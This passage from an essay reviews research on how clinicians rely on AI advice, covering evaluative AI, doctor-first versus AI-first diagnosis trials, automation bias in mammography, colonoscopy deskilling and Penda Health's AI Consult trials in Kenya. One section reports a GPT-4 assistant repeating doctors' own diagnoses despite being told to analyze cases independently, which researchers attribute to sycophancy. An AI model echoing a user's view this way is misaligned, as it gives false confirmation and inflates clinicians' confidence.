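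The AI was silent at random, so its silence did not improve the quality of its advice. A real system could stay silent when it is likely to be wrong, which would leave users with less bad advice to catch. But if users wrongly believe that the silence is selective, they may accept the remaining advice because they think the bad advice has been filtered out.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller argues that an advisor should usually withhold its recommendation. He describes two friends with excellent judgment, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, as Miller says most AI advisors do. Prudence asks what you propose, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller asked more than 100 people at a talk which friend they preferred, only three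 chose Bluster.

He calls the alternative "evaluative AI". A doctor who suspects one disease can ask it for the evidence and, if the evidence counts against that disease, ask about another. It resembles programs that critique clinicians' plans, except that the doctor can use it before settling on a plan and controls which possibilities get attention. Evaluative AI keeps the doctor's attention on what is causing the patient's symptoms, whereas an ordinary explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer and leaves the doctor to work out why the AI produced it.

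Miller accepts that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance somewhat, but he is wary of designs that try to replace intuition with slow analysis. Experts often use intuition to generate a short list of likely answers, which they then test. He cites a study of stomach and bowel complaints in which diagnosis by intuition was more accurate than formal reasoning from hypotheses. Evaluative AI helps experts test their likely answers without replacing the intuition that produced them.

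Such a system can calculate the "weight of evidence", which compares how often a feature appears when a diagnosis is true with how often it appears when the diagnosis is false. Suppose an irregular border occurs in 60 percent of melanomas and 10 percent of other skin lesions. Seeing one multiplies the odds of melanoma by six. If an even color occurs in 20 percent of melanomas and 40 percent of other lesions, seeing it halves the odds. Seeing both features triples the odds if they are independent. If one lesion in ten is a melanoma, the odds then rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or a probability of 25 percent.

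*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool that uses this method to display the evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. Weights of evidence leave out how common a disease is, so there is a risk that the doctor will forget to account for it. In the example, the evidence favors melanoma three to one, yet the lesion is probably something else because melanoma was unlikely to begin with.

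*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments that compared evaluative AI, which shows people evidence for each hypothesis, with a recommendation plus an explanation and with an explanation alone. People who used evaluative AI decided more accurately and over-relied less than people who got recommendations, but under-relied slightly more. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with the same three-way comparison and adds that evaluative AI did not slow decisions. The accuracy gain is an improvement on cognitive forcing in the meal experiment, where overall accuracy stayed the same.

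The approach has two weaknesses. A doctor who never thinks of the right disease will never ask about it, unless the system also suggests possibilities, which Miller allows. And if the AI is much more accurate than the doctor, hiding its answer leads to more wrong diagnoses. Miller recommends evaluative AI for decisions that are fairly infrequent and important, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. But the more important the decision, the more harm a wrong diagnosis does. If an AI were right 98 percent of the time and a doctor using its evidence were right 85 percent of the time, it would be hard to justify withholding the AI's answer from a patient.

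Questions about what someone should care about have no correct answer to withhold, so that problem does not arise. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. Each person saw replies from three AI advisors and chose which to ask. The most popular advisor, chosen 40 percent of the time, reasoned from the person's own values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. People may want an advisor to take their priorities seriously and still challenge the choice those priorities seem to favor.

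### Would this work outside the laboratory?

People in these experiments answer a series of similar questions for small payments, so they may follow an AI more readily than they would at work. Buçinca and colleagues paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes and 26 questions, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch. They excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate in more than 55 percent of their answers. Some of the rest may have been only a little more attentive. Boredom and low stakes are a more serious concern than the task being too easy, since people without AI found the right ingredient less than half the time.

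Good evidence suggests that stakes affect how much people rely on AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that pay affected over-reliance. Participants in the film experiments consulted the AI less when mistakes cost them money, but even then they rarely admitted ignorance. Professionals also make these errors. The doctors in the trust experiments accepted wrong diagnoses, although they too were working online for a few dollars. The airline pilots who chose Hanover in a simulated diversion had more reason to take the exercise seriously. Low stakes probably make over-reliance look larger than it is, but they do not cause it.

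Laboratory studies could also understate overreliance on AI. Their simulated AIs are usually wrong about a quarter of the time, so participants get frequent reminders to check the answers. People would get very few such reminders from an advisor that errs once in 50 cases.

It is less clear whether the remedies would last. Participants in the meal experiment used each design for only 13 questions, including one for practice. Over months, people could learn to read email during the 30-second wait, enter any first answer to get to the advice, or click the button for the advice without thinking first. Some evidence already suggests that the effects could fade. Counterarguments worked less well when people saw them every time, and the self-rated financial experts grew less receptive within eight decisions. Employers might also remove a delay that their staff complain about, particularly if removing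 it does not reduce overall accuracy.

Buçinca and colleagues expect some resistance and suggest using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A designer would then need to predict those cases, which is difficult. Xu and colleagues, for example, found that their model's confidence gave little indication of where people could correct it.

People may be more willing to keep up the effort when it gets them something they need. Building a plan in small steps made the plan easier for the rover operators to explain at the approval meeting, but a 30-second wait gives users no comparable benefit.

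## Diagnosis with language models: doctor first, AI first, or both compared

One form of cognitive forcing makes people answer before they see the AI's advice. Researchers have tested both this order and the reverse with doctors, because an earlier trial had found that simply giving doctors a language model helped them little.

That trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, a leading model at the time, alongside their usual reference sources, and the others had only those sources. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a gap that chance could easily produce. GPT-4 on its own scored 92 percent.

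The scores were out of 19 points, with 3 for naming plausible diagnoses, 12 for listing the findings that supported or opposed them, and 4 for the final diagnosis and next steps, so they are not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. This scoring gives a model that writes out evidence quickly and thoroughly an advantage over a doctor with about ten minutes per case. The researchers had also refined the prompt they used to test the model alone, while the doctors wrote their own. But the doctors could have asked GPT-4 for the same evidence, and judging by their scores, they seem to have got little of it.

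### Two assessments and a comparison

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave the same cases to 70 doctors and scored them the same way, but changed how the model worked with them. They wrote standing instructions for a version of GPT-4, so a doctor only had to paste in the case. The model listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and suggested seven next steps. It then wrote a synthesis that set out where its assessment and the doctor's agreed and disagreed, and criticized both. If the doctor suggested pneumonia and the model suggested a blood clot in the lung, for example, the synthesis could point to findings that either diagnosis left unexplained. The doctor could then question the model freely before giving final answers.

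In the AI-first group, 27 doctors saw the AI's assessment from the start and could ask for the synthesis. In the doctor-first group, 43 doctors answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. They read the AI's assessment and the synthesis, then kept or revised their answers. The AI in the doctor-first group served as a critic, like AI Consult, a program that doctors use in Kenyan clinics.

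| How the case was answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% |

The paper gives both figures for the AI alone, perhaps because one is the average and the other is a rounded median. The AI scored highest by either figure, but its lead over the assisted doctors could have been due to chance.

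The three-point gap between the two orders could also be due to chance. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percent higher on the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several secondary comparisons. The AI-first group also took slightly less time per case (631 seconds versus 688), though this too could be chance.

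In the doctor-first group, the researchers could compare each doctor's answers before and after the AI's input. On those same four points, scores rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12, or 8 percent. Altogether the doctors gained 102 points and lost 13. That is a good result on a test, but in a hospital its value would depend on which points were lost, since abandoning a correct diagnosis can do far more harm than leaving out a useful blood test.

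It is unclear how much the synthesis contributed. The AI-first group did at least as well even though the synthesis was optional for them, and in 10 percent of doctor-first cases the model failed to display one. The standing instructions may have mattered more, because they saved doctors from having to write a good prompt. The doctors were also more used to such tools. About 39 percent used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16 percent of the doctors Goh and colleagues recruited for the earlier trial a year before.

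Few of the gains can have come from long discussion with the AI. Fourteen of the 43 doctors in the doctor-first group, about a third, typed nothing beyond what the procedure required. All 14 still changed some of their answers after reading the AI's assessment.

### When the AI repeats the doctor's diagnoses

A second opinion is useful because it might differ from the first. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it often didn't, so they examined 29 cases from each group. In 48 percent of the doctor-first cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses.

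Some overlap would occur anyway, because the doctor and the AI were working on the same case. To estimate how much, the researchers compared the lists the AI had produced when it went first with the diagnoses that doctors in the other group had given for the same cases. The AI had not seen those diagnoses, and all three appeared in its list in only 3 percent of cases. The samples were small, and the researchers thought of the comparison only after the trial, but 14 cases against one is a large difference. For next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 percent.

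A language model's output depends on all the text it receives, and here it received the doctor's answers together with the case. Telling the model to ignore those answers doesn't remove their influence. Everett and colleagues also suspect sycophancy, which they attribute to training on people's ratings of replies.

The AI's list had room for five diagnoses, so when three of them were the doctor's own, at most two could be new. The AI's agreement is also weaker evidence if it tends to repeat diagnoses it has been shown. Suppose a doctor's diagnosis is right 70 percent of the time, and an AI that has not seen it would list it 90 percent of the time when it is right and 20 percent of the time when it is wrong. If the AI lists the diagnosis, the probability that it is right rises to 91 percent. Now suppose the AI has seen the diagnosis first, and lists it 95 percent of the time when it is right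 and 60 percent of the time when it is wrong. Agreement then raises the probability only to 79 percent.

A doctor who didn't know the AI was repeating their diagnosis would be too confident in it. In the trial, 97 percent of the doctor-first group agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list of diagnoses.

The doctors' answers clearly influenced the AI, but this was not steering, because someone who asks for a second opinion wants an independent one. A diagnosis is a claim of fact, so an advisor should weigh the doctor's reasons for it and not agree just to be polite.

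Designers could prevent much of this by controlling what the model receives. The software could send it only the case while the doctor is working, and hide its assessment until the doctor has answered. A separate request could then produce the synthesis. This arrangement, which Everett and colleagues did not test, would keep the two assessments independent until they are compared, though the doctor or the model could still defer too readily after that.

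### When the advice is wrong

The trial included no planted errors, so it provides little evidence about whether doctors would notice one. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps determine follow-up care. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

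| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied accuracy on the 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70 percent on those 40 images. Only the most experienced group scored higher, by about one percentage point. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that this group averaged more than 15 years in the job. But every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images alone.

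Radiologists can also miss a cancer because the AI did not flag it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median cancer detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI had missed the cancer. Readers also spent less time looking at these images. This fits the view that people pay less attention to tasks a machine is already handling.

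Experience seems to help, but the studies disagree about how much. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, junior residents' accuracy in choosing what to do next fell from 77.3 to 45.3 percent, while senior residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7 to 89.3 percent. The senior residents might have done worse with subtler errors. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the senior residents had very little confidence in them.

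A language model can surround an error with plausible reasoning, which may make the error harder to spot than a wrong number. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

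Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the three sound recommendations were equally useful to both groups, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that contained one. Doctors did not have to look at the recommendations, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent did.

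The training evidently didn't make the doctors immune to flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group and no group working without AI, so it is unclear whether the training helped or whether flawed advice was worse than none. Dratsch's suggested safeguards were displaying the AI's confidence, teaching users how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammogram experiment tested none of these, and accountability had mixed effects on pilots and students.

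The harm in practice depends on how often the AI is wrong. The planted errors affected 30 percent of the suggestions in the main part of the mammogram experiment and half the cases in the Pakistani trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Swedish screening trial with much better results. The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. Radiologists may well have overlooked some cancers that the AI missed, but they found more cancers overall with AI support.

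### A copilot during the consultation

Doctors usually build up a case by asking questions rather than receiving it complete in writing, and an AI can help while they do so. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that 13 Spanish family doctors held with a language model playing the patient. In 140 of them, a program built on GPT-4o listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to carry out.

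Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the right one was among them in 74.6 percent of consultations with the copilot and 62.3 percent without it. The right diagnosis was also listed first more often with the copilot (57 percent compared with 47.8 percent), but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11 percent longer with the copilot.

The program also ran in the background when doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could measure how often doctors made the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its suggestions. The other experiments on wrong advice lacked this measure. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching first diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent), compared with 19 of 47 (40 percent) for doctors who couldn't.

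Much of the apparent over-reliance would therefore probably have happened anyway, since the same misleading symptoms can fool both a doctor and a model. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but with so few cases, the true effect could be anything from slightly below zero to an increase of 37 points. The trial therefore doesn't show that the copilot is safe in this respect.

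The copilot seemed to help most on hard cases, raising accuracy by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowering it by 8 in the easiest. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers judged difficulty by how often unassisted doctors got a case wrong. Each case had about three unassisted attempts, so a few unlucky failures could make it look harder than it was and inflate the copilot's apparent benefit.

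The trial also favored the copilot by barring the unassisted doctors from using reference sources, which Goh and colleagues had allowed. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the copilot.

### How often the team falls short of its AI

Doctors with GPT-4 scored well below the model alone in the first trial, and slightly below it in the second. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations.

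When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed the people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

In one set of experiments, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. Both tasks used the same interface and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI. In identifying birds, they scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, as AI improves, there will be more tasks on which people working with it do worse than the AI alone.

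In more than 95 percent of the systems analyzed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the findings mainly concern that arrangement. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. These had better results on average, but there were too few to rule out chance. Displaying explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference across the whole set.

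*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the same researchers' earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI by itself. Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This time, explanations also went with larger gains over people alone. The experiments differed in many other ways, so these comparisons don't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

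Medicine follows the general pattern. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

The comparison leaves out much of a doctor's work. In both GPT-4 trials, doctors had already interviewed and examined the patients, ordered the first tests and decided which findings to write down. The model received an organized summary of the results. A doctor who notices that a patient is hiding how much they drink can give the AI a fact missing from the written case. Having doctors gather facts and the AI propose diagnoses could make good use of both, but neither trial measured this.

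The scores also don't account for what the patient wants. Two patients with the same likely diagnosis may reasonably choose different next steps if one wants certainty and the other wants to avoid an invasive test. A doctor can pass that preference on to the AI as guidance about ends.

### Whether doctors lose the skill

Doctors can catch an AI's errors only while they can still diagnose without it. The best-known evidence that this ability may fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics began using it routinely. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The decline remained after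 the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex.

Critics have questioned whether AI caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. Busier doctors might find fewer growths even without losing skill. Sánchez considers such before-and-after comparisons grounds for further research, since other things may have changed over the same period. Yuichi Mori, one of the study's researchers, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

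Mori also worked on a trial that found no such effect, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
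|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After its removal, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. This study has a stronger design than the earlier one because it followed the same doctors through all three phases, but it could still miss a real loss of skill. Inexperienced doctors would normally improve over such a long period, which might hide some harm from the AI. The 5-millimeter limit could also hide a loss. In a trial that Sánchez describes, much of the AI's benefit came from finding adenomas of 5 millimeters or less, and doctors could become worse at spotting these without any change in the Norwegian figures.

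AI might even teach beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the unaided work of six doctors and found that training with AI was associated with better results later. Six doctors are too few to settle the matter, but beginners may gain from seeing what they would have missed, while experts have more to lose by looking less carefully.

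None of these studies compared different ways of using the AI. The colonoscopy systems mark growths while the doctor is still searching, so the doctor gets less practice at searching alone. A doctor who must commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's diagnosis keeps practicing on every case. That may justify the doctor-first order even if seeing the AI first gives slightly better scores in the short term. Everett and colleagues could not test this, because each doctor in their trial took part for only an hour.

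## Programs that check the human's own plan: a blood bank and Kenyan clinics

Like the doctor-first order, a critic keeps clinicians in practice. But the researchers who built the first medical critics chose the design because doctors disliked being told what to do by a computer.

Perry Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, described ATTENDING, a program that reviewed a doctor's plan for anesthetizing a patient and discussed the risks and the trade-offs between them. Trainee anesthetists were already using it experimentally. A companion paper, *ATTENDING* (1983), suggests that doctors might accept such a program more readily than one that in effect tells them what to do, and that this approach might avoid some social and legal problems. The same year, Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe adapted ONCOCIN, a program that recommended chemotherapy, to critique a doctor's plan. Doctors had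 complained about having to override its recommendations when their own plans differed only slightly.

By the 1990s, critiquing programs had spread to fields such as software engineering and desktop publishing. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, notes that they can suggest improvements or alternatives as well as point out risks.

Gertner (1994), in *Critiquing*, gives the example of an inexperienced surgeon whose patient has an abdominal gunshot wound and is losing blood quickly. The surgeon decides on a CT scan. A senior colleague points out that an X-ray would provide the same information sooner, and suggests a second X-ray of the chest in case the bullet traveled upward. Gertner was building a program to give this kind of advice. It would infer the surgeon's goals from the orders, compare the orders with its own plan, and comment only if the difference mattered.

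The program's parent system, TraumAID, could already write complete treatment plans. Expert judges compared its plans with the care that 97 patients had received, and found the actual care unacceptable in 14 cases and TraumAID's plan unacceptable in 4. Gertner nevertheless thought it unreasonable to expect doctors to abandon their own judgment and follow TraumAID. A list of recommendations also doesn't help a doctor who has already decided to do something else, whereas a critic starts from what the doctor intends. But when the program plans better than the doctors do, a critic improves care only if they act on its comments.

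### Identifying antibodies

In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a critic on a task that medical technologists do in blood banks. Before a transfusion, technologists must identify which antibodies a patient's blood contains, because some antibodies destroy donated red cells. They mix the patient's serum with sample cells that carry known markers, then use the pattern of reactions to rule antibodies out. They can easily stop at one antibody that explains every reaction and miss a second.

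One group of technologists worked on four cases with the critic, and another group worked on the same cases without decision support. The group with the critic misdiagnosed fewer cases. Chance alone would produce a difference that large fewer than five times in a million.

This is strong evidence that the critic was better than no help. It doesn't show that a critic is better than a program that recommends an answer, because the experiment didn't test one. The task also suits a critic unusually well. Each case has a right answer, and technologists reach it through steps that a program can check, whereas a clinic visit is much less orderly.

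### How AI Consult reads a visit

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship and treat people of all ages for all kinds of complaints. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company introduced AI Consult, a program that uses a language model to critique officers' notes.

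In the first version, from 2024, officers had to click a button during the visit and choose what they wanted feedback on. Penda's staff reviewed 100 of the responses, gave 85 of them one of the top two scores on a five-point scale, and found none harmful. But officers used the tool in only about 60 percent of visits and often didn't act on correct advice. Korom and colleagues blame the need to interrupt the visit. A button also does little for mistakes officers haven't noticed, because they have to suspect that something is wrong before they click it.

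The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. When an officer fills in a field such as the diagnosis and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action, in less than three seconds on average. The table shows what each color means and how often independent physicians found a significant error in visits where that was the last color the model gave.

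| Color | What the officer sees | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | A check mark | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | A bell, which the officer may open or ignore | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | A pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge | 46.2% | 68.1% |

The colors carry information, but physicians still found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended with a green check mark for treatment. Some of these may not have been real errors, since two physicians reading the same notes often disagreed. Still, an officer who takes the check mark as proof that the treatment is correct risks the same kind of omission error as the students who missed events when their flight aid did not alert them.

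Penda spent much of its effort on when to check the notes and what should trigger an alert. It first considered checking them only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the next steps to the patient and felt uncomfortable changing them. Early versions also showed too many red alerts about missing details of the patient's history. The alerts were reasonable, but satisfying all of them would have required too drastic a change in how officers worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It added the green check mark because officers kept waiting in case an alert was coming.

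Penda steers AI Consult far more than its officers do. It wrote the model's instructions, which include Kenyan guidelines, and decided what triggers a red alert. Officers can reject any comment, but they can't change what the model checks for. They can try to correct it by adding facts to the notes, but this doesn't always work. One officer complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

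### Getting officers to act on the alerts

Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its officers from January to April 2025. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits from this period. For the other officers, the model ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown, so the researchers could see whether the alerts changed anything.

At first the alerts made little difference. In 35 to 40 percent of visits, the last alert for at least one part of the visit was red, whether or not the officer could see it. Penda's managers thought most of the red alerts were sound, so after a month they began "active deployment". Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached other officers. Managers told officers how often they left visits "in red" and how they ranked among their peers. They also asked officers to write their notes during the visit, because some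 had been writing them after the patient left to collect medicine.

The share of visits left in red fell to 20 percent among officers who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40 percent among the rest. A panel of 108 physicians then rated a sample of visits without knowing which officers had the tool. During the coaching period, officers with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. These results imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent. In the first month, the reductions were only 6 and 4 percent, and either could have been due to chance.

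Coaching probably accounts for some of this improvement, but Penda had also fixed a problem that slowed the alerts during the first month. The margins of error for the two periods also overlap.

Ranking officers by how often they leave a visit in red is also a problem, because it rewards agreeing with the AI even when the AI is wrong. By the end of the study, the 10% of officers with the lowest rates left no visits in red. They may have considered each alert and agreed with it, or learned to defer to the AI.

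Officers could also clear some alerts by writing more. The median note was 600 characters with AI Consult and 490 without it. The physicians on the panel judged the visits from those notes, so some of the drop in errors may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Fuller notes are unlikely to explain the whole drop, since officers with the tool also prescribed the wrong medication less often.

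The share of visits in which the model's first comment was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among officers with the tool, while it stayed between 45 and 50 percent for the others. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were learning to avoid common mistakes. The trend is at least the opposite of the skill loss that some researchers reported in colonoscopy. But officers may partly have learned to write notes that the model rates well, and nobody tested them afterward without the tool.

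The improvement came with longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. For an officer who sees five patients an hour, an extra 3.4 minutes with each would add 17 minutes of work. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### The trial of patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether AI Consult made patients better off. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

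Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, however, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI Consult (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are consistent with anything from a 45 percent reduction in the odds to an 8 percent increase.

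The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups of officers were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw an officer without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker or more likely to come back, the unadjusted rates are misleading. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is adjusted, and the actual number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

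The trial was too small to settle whether patients benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 percent to 1 percent, a large effect to expect from comments on a doctor's notes. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so that rate would mean 2,000 fewer failures annually. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

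Several features of the trial could also have hidden a benefit:

- Two weeks is too short to see the results of treating a condition such as high blood pressure.
- Penda's care was already good by local standards. An earlier system of automatic reminders, together with other improvements, had raised compliance with guidelines from 40 to over 90 percent.
- The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the comparison group may have already learned from the tool.

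Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so better notes don't necessarily mean better care. The researchers found no clear improvement in the specific treatments they checked. For patients with a fever, officers made the right decision about antibiotics 42 percent of the time with AI Consult and 46 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

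The model cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower with AI Consult, though the researchers did not decide to look at spending until after the trial. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospitalizations to AI Consult, but the trial could not rule out rare harms.

### Sound advice that officers left unused

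The family physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the model's advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, a total of about 92 percent. They were neutral on 40 and considered 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the officer's response was justified in only 284 cases.

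The other 716 include every kind of response, not only refusals of good advice, but the totals allow a minimum estimate of under-reliance. Even if all 82 alerts with neutral or unsafe advice drew an unjustified response, and so did all 195 that officers followed fully, there were at least 439 cases in which an officer ignored some or all of the model's sound advice without good reason, in the panel's view. Over-reliance could have been a problem in only a small share of cases, because so little of the advice was bad. These were real visits, where a mistake could hurt someone.

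Under-reliance also makes the main result harder to interpret. The trial measured the effect of giving officers AI Consult while leaving them free to ignore it, and Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use it. That is a fair test of what would happen if a clinic turned the tool on, but the advice might do more good if officers acted on it.

During the first month of the earlier study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the officer saw them, because red alerts did not appear reliably at that stage. In another case, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer from the comparison group. The model had flagged the danger, but only in the hidden log.

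Officers had some reasons for not following every suggestion from the model. In the earlier study, they complained about too many alerts, recommendations that kept changing, and drugs that were not available locally. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that the advice was helpful about half the time, though seldom wrong. This is consistent with the panel's 92 percent, since advice can be safe and appropriate without being very useful. Njeri also described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and recommended a heart examination, which led to the diagnosis of a congenital defect.

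The pop-ups made officers acknowledge an alert, but they could click without thinking about it. A clinic could ask officers to type a short reason whenever they reject a red alert, which would give the model facts it lacked and give managers a better measure than the share of visits left in red. But officers might find it easier to comply, or might stop recording their disagreements. Health workers in a Nigerian experiment had to write an explanation if they reported an error by the AI. They reported errors in 0.5 percent of visits, yet more than half said at the end that the AI had sometimes made errors.

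### Reviewers who had met the patient

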